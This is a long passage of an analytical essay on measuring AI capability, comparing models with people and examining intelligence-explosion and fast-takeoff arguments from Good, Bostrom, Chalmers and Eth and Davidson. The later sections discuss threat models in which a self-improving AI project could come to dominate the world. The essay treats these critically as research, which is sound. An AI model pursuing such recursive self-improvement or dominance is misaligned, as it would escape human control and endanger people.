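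AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they beat specialised programs at many language tasks they had not been specifically trained for.

For the correlations to appear in the contingent world, some developers must also do more of everything than others. A company with ten times the budget can hire experts in law, medicine and programming, and its models will lead in all three even if progress in one doesn't help the others. Time has the same effect, since each year's models build on all the work that developers have already paid for.

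Epoch's post treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and on tasks that a model does by itself, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be wasteful if improving one ability improved them all. But such training may also bring wider benefits, so the spending doesn't settle the question.

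Epoch proposes testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained them for. Results that closely followed the general factor would favour the deep world, and results unrelated to it would favour the contingent one. But outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models fail at them, which would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

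Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test, though for a different purpose. They adapted three psychological tests for ten recent models. The models had to complete visual puzzles with a missing piece, search boxes for hidden tokens without repeating themselves, and work out a sorting rule that changed without warning. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. However, scores on the picture version of the puzzles correlated with that average at only 0.09.

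With at most ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The picture puzzles also correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract puzzles, but only six models had taken both. Perhaps these models have a visual reasoning ability that is partly separate from their other abilities. The three tests are also famous in psychology, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them, and the tests may not count as unusual.

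An experiment would be more decisive than another correlation. Researchers could take copies of one model, train each on a single skill, such as chemistry or chess, and then test all of them on skills left out of the training. If the link between abilities is deep, every copy should improve at nearly everything. If it is contingent, each copy should improve only at the skill it was trained on. The most likely result is mixed, with larger gains on tasks more closely related to the trained skill, and the experiment would measure how quickly the gains shrink as tasks become less related.

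The answer determines what we can infer from a high score on a general index. In the deep world, abilities that nobody has tested rise along with the ECI, so a rising ECI is a warning about them. In the contingent world, a model could lead on every benchmark and still be poor at a task that no developer had paid for. A developer could also train a model to be very good at something dangerous while its general score hardly moved. Abilities in that world would go on rising together only while developers could afford to improve all of them, since every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for", in the post's words.

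## Whether people and machines fit on one scale

The general factor behind language models' scores comes from comparing models with one another, so it can rank models but not people. Giving people the same benchmarks doesn't easily solve this, because people find some benchmarks easy that models find hard, and vice versa.

On VPCT, a test of predicting where a ball in a drawing will end up, three volunteers answered almost every question correctly, while many models did poorly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, people with or working towards doctorates in other subjects scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The best language model has scored 94.6%.

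The formula behind the ECI gives each test-taker one capability, and a higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark. The formula can't reproduce both results, because the ball test would put people above the models and the science test would put people below them.

A strong general factor among models doesn't prevent this, as six invented test-takers show.

| Test-taker | Science score | Puzzle score |
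|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 30 |
| Model C | 80 | 50 |
| Person D | 20 | 70 |
| Person E | 30 | 80 |
| Person F | 40 | 90 |

The two scores correlate perfectly among the three models and among the three people, so someone who analysed either group alone would find a perfect general factor. Across all six, however, the correlation is −0.37, and we cannot use either group's factor to determine whether Model C is ahead of Person F.

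### Adding people to the index

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organisation, published an analysis that put people and models in the same table. The Lab grouped published human scores into nine tiers and rebuilt the ECI with each tier as an extra test-taker. The tiers run from the average human, through skilled generalists (educated people working outside their own field), to domain experts, top performers and committees of experts. Two are for high-school students.

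The lab first put AIs and humans on one axis, but only after removing eight benchmarks that people find easy, including VPCT and the ARC-AGI abstract puzzles. The resulting index leaves out much of what people do better than machines. The lab called a single axis for both "arguably quite objectionable" and then fitted four axes.

In the four-axis version, each test-taker has four abilities, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$. Each benchmark $b$ has four loadings, which state how much each ability counts on it, a difficulty $d_b$, and a floor $c_b$, the score that guessing would earn. In outline, the expected score is

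$$c_b + (1 - c_b)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_{b1}\theta_1 + a_{b2}\theta_2 + a_{b3}\theta_3 + a_{b4}\theta_4 - d_b)}}$$

This is the ECI's S-shaped curve with a weighted sum of four abilities in place of a single ability. Suppose, using only two of the four, that a person has abilities of 2 for puzzles and −1 for science, and a language model has −0.5 and 2.5. A puzzle benchmark has loadings of 1.5 on puzzles and 0.1 on science, a difficulty of 0 and no floor. The person's weighted sum is 2.9, which gives an expected score of 95%, and the language model's is −0.5, which gives 38%. A four-option science exam has loadings of 0.2 and 1, a difficulty of 0.5 and a floor of 25% from guessing. The person's expected score there is 44% and the language model's is 90%, so two abilities are enough for the person to lead on one test and the language model on the other.

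The lab compared the versions by estimating how well each would predict scores it hadn't been fitted to. The measure adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a version gives to those scores, so a lead of 1 means that the scores together were about 2.7 times as probable under the better version. The four-axis version beat the one-axis version by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, and the three-axis version by 191.

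That is overwhelming evidence against one axis for this collection of test-takers and benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about people, because some of the gain could come from differences among the models, such as Epoch's "Claudiness". It shows that four axes are better than one or three, but not that four is the right number.

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The third column gives the majority result from its repeated runs.

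| Axis | Typical benchmarks | The best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of weapons-related biology and chemistry | Above every human tier |
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average humans, roughly level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Roughly level with skilled generalists |
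| Legacy QA | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Below people, but no leading model has taken the tests that best define this axis |

The best models outscore human experts by a wide margin on science tests. On the chemistry questions of WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, specialists with doctorates scored 43% and the best model 81%. On the biology questions, specialists scored 60.5% and the best model 87.5%. On GPQA Diamond, experts scored 81% and the best model 94.6%.

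But every model since 2023 also ranks above all the human tiers on this axis, and hardly anyone thinks the models of 2023 were better scientists than committees of experts. The lab explains that these benchmarks reward breadth of recall across a whole field. A chemist with a doctorate knows one area of chemistry thoroughly, while a language model has read something about all of it. The axis may mostly measure breadth of recall, despite having "reasoning" in its name.

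The lab also extrapolated from recent trends. It projected that models would match domain experts on Fluid Intelligence by spring 2027 and overtake top performers around mid-2028. It expected them to surpass committees of experts on Agentic Capabilities by mid-2027. These dates assume that progress continues at its recent rate, and the 95% ranges extend several years beyond them.

### How much of the answer the lab put in

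The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, an average of about six per test-taker. With so little data, very different arrangements of abilities and loadings fit the scores equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The lab therefore added two assumptions.

The analysis made two assumptions. The first was that each new release in a family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus line, probably improves on the one before, though the data could outweigh this. The second fixed the order of the human tiers regardless of the data. A domain expert had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as any of its members.

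This builds dominance among people into the analysis, which matters most for the abstract puzzles. The lab's table has no expert scores on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. Its human scores on those tests come from average people, committees of average people, and some science and engineering graduates whom the lab counted as skilled generalists. The experts' lead over machines on that axis therefore comes largely from the rule that experts can't be worse than generalists, and the projected date for machines to overtake them depends on that rule too. The rule may not hold for puzzles, since a chemistry professor in her sixties may well be slower at them than a student of twenty.

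Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed people differently from the other six. On average, they put the human tiers 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.71 higher on Fluid Intelligence. On science, they moved the tiers by only 0.04. Both placements fit the scores equally well. If the minority runs are right, the best models are about to pass every human tier at long practical tasks but are still below the average person at abstract puzzles. So the data don't yet settle where people stand on Agentic Capabilities, the axis that best reflects whether a machine can get things done.

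Some of the human scores also come from very few people. On the hardest problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the skilled generalist score (40%) comes from one computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics, and the domain expert score (90%) comes from one student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Better human data would improve this analysis more than adding another hundred language models.

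### Fixing the scales before anyone takes a test

The lab let the scores determine the axes. The ADeLe Team, whose method appeared in *Nature* in 2026, thinks this is a mistake with AI. Factor analysis misses any ability that all the test-takers share or all lack, whether they are people or models. Psychologists can tolerate this because the population of human test-takers changes slowly, but the population of models changes every few months. The team blames these rapid changes and the narrow choice of benchmarks for the disagreement among studies that have found one, two or three factors in language models.

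ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", rates how much a task demands of each of 18 abilities defined in advance. These include attention, comprehension, reasoning, metacognition (roughly, thinking about one's own thinking) and knowledge of various sciences, and each has its own rubric. A question about the right dose of a drug might demand little reading, some arithmetic and a lot of medical knowledge. One of the scales, Volume, rates how long the task would take a person, which is close to METR's time horizon.

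The researchers then measured how often a system succeeds at each level of each demand, which gives a profile of 18 levels. They predict whether the system will solve a new task by comparing this profile with the task's demands.

They tested the method on 15 language models. They measured the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than a task it failed, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Across the models, this ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar kinds of task, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for kinds of task the predictor had never seen. These predictions are far from certain, but an average benchmark score gives no prediction about a particular question.

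ADeLe suits comparisons between people and machines because it rates how demanding each task is. A person who can handle reasoning tasks up to a certain level stays at that level whoever else takes the test, whereas a model's position on the ECI depends partly on which other models and benchmarks Epoch has included. The team believes that such scales could apply to humans, animals and machines. The published profiles, however, are of language models from early 2025 or before, which are much weaker than today's.

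Someone still had to choose the 18 abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that there is no privileged way to divide intelligence into parts. The ADeLe team replies that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check how well the scales predict success and drop those that don't help. This answers half of the objection well, since researchers can use predictive success to choose between lists of abilities, but not to decide how much reasoning should count relative to chemistry in a total score. ADeLe gives no total, so using it to compare a person with a machine produces 18 separate comparisons.

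The team used the same ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were claimed to test with those they did test. For nine benchmarks, including one called "Reasoning", there was no overlap, and the highest overlap was 40%. A person and a machine could therefore get the same mark on a "reasoning" test without either having shown much reasoning.

The team also goes too far in calling it inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged, meaning far above people on some tasks and far below them on others. The two beliefs are compatible because jaggedness compares models with people, while the underlying abilities are factors that describe differences among models. In the invented table above, the models differ in only one way, and all of them are good at science and bad at puzzles by human standards. We should expect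 this combination if developers build their models in similar ways from similar data.

### Grading machines against a list of human abilities

Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues also fixed their list in advance in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), but they took it from psychology. They define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use ten broad areas, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, the modern form of Carroll's hierarchy. Each area counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

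The equal weights are as arbitrary as those in any other total, but a system with full marks in all ten areas scores 100% whatever the weights are, so the definition itself doesn't need a single scale. It requires a machine to match an educated adult on each item of a list, much as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to exceed people in nearly every domain.

A list of human abilities may not suit machines. The human hierarchy came from studying how people differ, and people who differ in memory or reading speed have much the same kind of brain. Nobody has shown that machines' abilities divide up in the same way. Lists of this kind are short and rest on decades of research, which Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) see as advantages in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a preprint from Google DeepMind. But they warn that a list of human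 abilities may lead us to overlook important skills that people don't have. They also point out that researchers haven't confirmed that a model which passes tests of human abilities will do well at practical work, so its scores are hard to interpret.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, makes the much stronger claim that testing machines against the human model is a category error, like measuring a river's athleticism by its speed. The evidence doesn't support this. Reddy gave nine models tests based on the human hierarchy and marked the answers both by exact match and by asking another AI to judge them. The correlation between the two sets of marks was only 0.175.

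Much of that disagreement seems to come from bad marking. Exact matching gives no credit to a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris, which has been the country's capital since..." when the answer key has "Paris". The paper also contradicts itself, reporting exact-match scores on general knowledge as near zero in one place and 100% in another. It calculates that eight models would all get perfect scores by chance only about once in $10^{120}$ attempts, but this treats their answers as random guesses, when models that knew the answers would all get perfect scores.

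So Reddy hasn't shown that comparisons with people are impossible. We can still check, item by item, whether a machine does what an educated adult can do, but we can't assume that a machine that scores high on memory and reasoning will have the other abilities that usually accompany them in a person.

### The profile in late 2026

The lab finished its analysis days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Astra's results changed both sides of the profile. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The lab's human baseline on FrontierMath is 35%, the combined share of problems solved by teams totaling about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists, who had four and a half hours and internet access. The teams had a different selection of problems and little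 time, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the gap.

The more surprising result was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out what the squares represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number that people need on their first attempt, and 100% means the player was at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level of every game.

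People can solve every game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. When it came out in March 2026, the best verified score for a model was about 0.5%, and in July it was 7.8%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra under one set-up and 99.9% under another. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

The set-ups differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and condensed histories had already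 tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6. Zeng and colleagues report 99% on the public games for two Claude models that came before Astra, using a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test it. ARC Prize hasn't verified this result, and the researchers used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80, then kept the better score.

The Standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, because every developer's model gets the same treatment. For comparing Astra with people, the higher score is arguably better. A person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and nobody would test people by wiping their memory between moves and leaving them only their notes. The gap between the scores also makes it unclear what we are placing on the scale, since the same model scores well below the human baseline or level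 with it depending on the software around it.

Later systems are uneven in other ways. In autumn 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 69.9% on a demanding programming benchmark, against 65.5% for Astra. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the gap was much wider on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, with Fable 5.2 scoring 64.9% and Astra 29.8%. Fable 5.1, released only that September, scored 27.6%. Machines' clumsiness is one of the weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on, and it decreased a lot on this test in one release, though only in simulation.

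Reliability is another weak spot. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, on a test of finding answers in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Five out of five is a strict standard, and there was no human score for comparison. But an employer would worry about an analyst who answered the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, even if the analyst could also do research mathematics.

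The newest test of this kind is deliberately simple. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces 544 questions in words and pictures. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Google checks whether a model answers such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. It says leading models improved significantly on the test over the previous six months.

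### Is jaggedness shrinking?

Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure this. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result, usually called a z-score, shows how many standard deviations the model is above or below people. They cap it at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all the tasks:

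$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar z\right)^2}$$

The index measures how much a system's pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses differs from that of people, regardless of its overall level. A model that is exactly 2 standard deviations better than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is 2 standard deviations worse at everything.

Their worked example uses two tests and two Google models. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the human average is 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the human average is 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8.

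| Model | AIME score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The older model scored far above people in mathematics and below them on visual puzzles. The newer one scored above them on both, and the index fell by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues present this to illustrate the method, and two tests are too few to establish a trend.

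The example also shows that an index like this can fall because the tests have maximum scores. Nobody can score more than 15 on the AIME or more than 100% on ARC-AGI-1, so the highest possible z-scores are 2.50 and 1.57. Any model with perfect marks on both has an index of 0.47, even if its real lead is enormous at mathematics and tiny at puzzles. As models approach perfect marks, the index moves towards 0.47, however their underlying abilities are changing. The cap at 3 also hides large leads.

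Morris and colleagues expect the frontier of AI to stay jagged, but they concede that the unevenness may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might be able to teach itself whatever it lacked. Results from 2026 give some support to that possibility. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to the human baseline, at least under one harness, and Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score at controlling a robot. Both weaknesses shrank quickly, while people got no better at the tasks where models already led.

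The tests make this hard to judge because their designers look for tasks that people find easy and current models fail. Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. It will receive some, and the next benchmark built from them will again show machines below people. How long each benchmark lasts is a better indicator, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

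## Catastrophe arguments that need an amount of intelligence

Mental tests and benchmarks rank people and models fairly well, but they are much less informative about how far apart two systems are. Some arguments for AI catastrophe depend on those distances, because they rest on the prediction that machine intelligence will grow faster and faster until people have no time to react. Bostrom argues that if a machine goes from roughly human to far beyond human intelligence within days or weeks, the first project to make this transition will probably finish it before any rival starts, and could become powerful enough to dominate the world. If the transition takes decades, he thinks several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will have an overwhelming lead.

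### From better machines to an explosion

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He thought it would be the last invention we would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion only requires ranking machines by intelligence, without measuring how much more intelligent one is than another. As Chalmers spells it out, a machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than any person could. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. The new machine can do the same, so we should expect a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

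But "ever more" doesn't mean "far more". The table gives three sets of labels for the same four machines.

| Machine | Labels A | Labels B | Labels C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Third | 3 | 8 | 1.75 |
| Fourth | 4 | 16 | 1.875 |

All three sets of labels put the machines in the same order. With labels A, intelligence grows steadily. With labels B, it grows exponentially, and with labels C, each step is half the size of the last and no machine ever reaches 2. If only the order means anything, all three columns are equally correct, and there is no fact about whether intelligence is exploding or levelling off. We need an interval scale to say that the steps are getting larger, and also a true zero to say that the fourth machine is eight times as intelligent as the first.

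A defender of Good can avoid some of this by naming landmarks, such as a machine beating every human mathematician. Whether and when that happens depends only on order and the calendar, so relabelling the scale can't change the date. But Good's argument doesn't supply any dates, and machines could keep improving without ever reaching a given landmark. People predict when machines will pass a landmark by modelling growth, and those models need units.

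### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's model is the best known. It makes the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Optimization power, $O$, is the effort that the machine's makers, the rest of the world and the machine itself put into improving it. Recalcitrance, $R$, is how hard the machine is to improve.

In his simplest case, all the effort comes from the machine, so $O = I$, and recalcitrance is a constant $k$. Intelligence then grows exponentially. In a more dramatic case, people supply a constant effort $c$, and recalcitrance falls as the machine improves ($R = 1/I$), so that its ability doubles every 18 months. Eventually the machine contributes as much as people do. From then on

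$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

and the next doubling takes only 7.5 months. The machine becomes a thousand times more capable in just under 18 months, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity. Bostrom offers both cases as illustrations, and expects physical limits to intervene before any machine gets that far.

Suppose we now record the logarithm of intelligence, $J = \ln I$, instead of $I$. This keeps every machine in the same order. In the simplest case, $J$ rises by the same amount every month, so the explosion has become a straight line. The equation for $J$ is

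$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \frac{O}{R\,I}$$

so the recalcitrance is now $R \times I$, which rises steeply as the machine improves. With one set of labels the machine is as easy to improve as ever, and with the other it gets harder all the time, although its history is identical. Until someone fixes the scale, "do smarter machines get harder to improve?" has no answer.

This problem affects Bostrom's critics as well as Bostrom. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. Benthall then shows that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as optimization power does, growth settles to a constant rate, with no explosion. But we can turn that linear growth into exponential growth by relabeling the intelligence scale. Benthall also writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. This is unfair, because Bostrom says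 a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as effort rose quickly enough.

Benthall makes more progress when he considers one definite task, prediction, instead of intelligence. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, or faster than its hardware allows. It can't improve its starting assumptions by thought alone, and it has to get new data from the world. He concludes that a machine can't produce an intelligence explosion purely by rewriting itself. This seems right, but the limits could be far above human ability, and AI developers keep supplying their machines with new chips and data.

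In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a commenter wrote that nobody can model an intelligence explosion without measuring intelligence, and asked how to compare three computers. The second might be twice as smart as the first because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Another participant suggested measuring productivity. A third objected that professional sport has a large economic impact without being much of an intellectual achievement, and that superintelligence might change the economy beyond recognition.

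Bostrom also has arguments for a fast takeoff that don't depend on the equation. In one, a machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but enormously faster, might master the Library of Congress within weeks. The reading group replied that such a machine would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models fit this reply, since developers trained them on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could match people at most tasks. Bostrom's point about hardware has held up better, because developers can run many more copies of a program as soon as they have the computers.

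### What the graphs of AI progress show

People often support claims of explosive growth with graphs. The best models have improved along a fairly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and exponentially on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither measures AI capability.

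Lewis separates two steps that any such graph requires. The first goes from the test score to whatever the test measures, and the second goes from there to what we care about. A rough connection at each step is enough for a ranking. If you score 6 out of 10 on a maths test and I score 4, you are probably better at maths. But we can't conclude that you are 50% better, because that requires an almost exact connection at both steps. Sprinting is a rare case where the connection is that close, since someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast.

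IQ doesn't meet this standard, because its spacing comes from the choice of a bell curve. The spacing of the ECI likewise comes from the choice of an S-shaped curve. Lewis adds that another choice would have fitted the data just as well. When Epoch's researchers replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was almost identical (an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-shaped curve).

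The time horizon looks more promising because minutes have equal steps and a true zero, but treating capability as proportional to it gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. That increase of 426 minutes would make a single update a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. On the version of the measure that requires an 80% success rate, the update would be 40% as large as all earlier progress. Lewis notes that any quantity that doubles every six months has this property, since the most recent seven months always add more than all the time before them.

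He suspects that the exponential comes more from people than from machines. The time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty, so a small gain in ability can cut a task from weeks to hours. The time also depends heavily on the person: METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired test-takers at tasks from METR's code. On a logarithmic scale, progress in the horizon looks roughly steady, and each doubling corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's set of tasks.

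Both graphs speed up in 2024, but Lewis thinks that changes in the tests may have caused both accelerations. METR's set combines short programming tasks with much longer ones, which separate models more sharply. For example, if two models get each step of a task right 90% and 95% of the time, they succeed on 12% and 36% of twenty-step tasks. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to speed up when it reached the long tasks. The benchmarks in the ECI also separated models more sharply from 2024, by a factor of about 1.5. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the acceleration could also be real.

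The replies to his essay mostly accept the diagnosis. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another objected that we should take the logarithm of the time horizon, as chess ratings do with players' odds of winning. Lewis answered that this makes the graph tidier but doesn't establish whether capability follows the horizon or its logarithm. A third pointed out that the ECI and the time horizon correlate at 0.85, and that people's scores on different mental tests also correlate. Lewis agreed that this supports the idea that some models are more capable in general, which is a claim about how models rank.

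Another reply is that the temperature scale was also a choice. Someone could insist that the step from 10 to 100 kelvin equals the step from 100 to 1,000, and nobody could prove them wrong with a thermometer. But physicists have good reason to prefer kelvin, because the laws of heat take a simple form in it. For example, the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the ratio of the two temperatures it runs between, measured in kelvin. Nobody has found comparable laws of intelligence that would favour one scale over the others.

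Lewis thinks we can do more than rank things in order. We can often tell that one gap is larger than another, as when we judge that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. We can judge machines in the same way. If an AI went in a month from helping programmers to outdoing all the world's scientists together, everyone would call that an explosion, whatever scale they preferred. The lack of units matters most for people who try to predict such an explosion by extending today's smooth curves.

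### Speed, numbers and self-amplifying abilities

One way to repair the argument is to replace intelligence with a quantity that we can count. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and machines equivalent to human researchers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years, so physical limits must stop the process before then. The assumptions may be false, but the arithmetic makes sense because speed has a true zero and equal steps. The number of AI researchers, which Solomonoff also expected to grow explosively, has both properties too.

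We can infer less from these quantities than from intelligence. A mouse's brain running a million times faster would still be unlikely to write a physics paper. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence.

He therefore offers a more general repair that doesn't assume a single quantity called intelligence. He calls an ability self-amplifying if increasing it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Skill at designing AI systems is an obvious candidate. If such an ability exists and nothing interferes, it will explode. So will any other ability that tracks it, meaning one that rises substantially when the first does. Someone worried about hacking, for example, would only have to show that hacking skill tracks skill at AI design.

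This is an improvement because it replaces one vague quantity with two claims that researchers can investigate. "Proportionate" still requires a scale, but only for one narrow ability, and we can choose a scale that has units. Whether other abilities improve along with it is an empirical question. Language models' abilities rise together, but if that is only because developers pay to improve each one, a machine could become extremely good at designing AI without becoming much better at anything else.

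### Counting doublings of software

The most developed version of this approach measures the efficiency of AI software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that also supported Lewis's essay, set it out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. We can count computations, so "twice as efficient" has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

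What matters in this approach is how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Call this number $r$. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Twice the efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month is proportional to efficiency. If $E$ is the total effort so far, efficiency grows as $E^r$, and

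$$\frac{dE}{dt} = k\,E^{\,r}$$

So each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if $r$ is above 1, get longer if it is below 1, and all take the same time if it is 1. The table uses an assumed time of six months for the first doubling.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort ($r$) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain |
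|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 2 years |

A modest difference in $r$ separates a sudden change from a gradual one, so we need good estimates of $r$, but the evidence is sparse. Eth and Davidson thought $r$ might well be above 1. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If twice as many AI researchers share the same chips, they will probably make less than twice the progress, and the loop will be weaker than in the table.

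The units become uncertain again when we ask what a developer can do with the extra efficiency. The developer can run more copies of the same system, which we can count, or make a better system. To put a better system into the equation, we have to know how many copies of the old one it is worth. For routine programming, we could find out by experiment. For some tasks there may be no such number, since it's far from obvious that average physicists, however many, would have discovered general relativity in 1915.

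Lewis makes a similar point about computation. A new model that matches an old one using a tenth of the computing power wouldn't necessarily be ten times as capable if it used the same amount. A forecast of runaway efficiency is therefore meaningful by itself, but a forecast of catastrophe also needs a claim about which dangerous abilities that efficiency would bring, and how soon.

### Thorstad's objection

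Thorstad thinks that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on "undersupported growth assumptions". One of his objections is that decades of exponential growth in computing power, which believers in an explosion often cite, may not bring exponential growth in intelligence. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains. After ten doublings, a computer has about a thousand times the power, but its performance may have risen by just ten equal steps. If intelligence in general behaves like this, it will grow only steadily while hardware grows exponentially.

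It follows from Lewis's essay that "steady" depends on the scale as much as "exponential" does. Chess ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning, so every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points. Ten doublings add 500 points, which looks like steady progress. But each doubling also multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33, so ten make them about 18 times better, which looks like exponential progress. Weather forecasting is a better example for Thorstad, since days ahead are a natural unit. Without a scale for intelligence as a whole, however, he can't show that it grows slowly. The missing scale is a bigger problem for his opponents, because they predict an explosion.

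Defenders can also reply that the loop doesn't require better hardware. In Eth and Davidson's model, the software improves while the chips stay the same.

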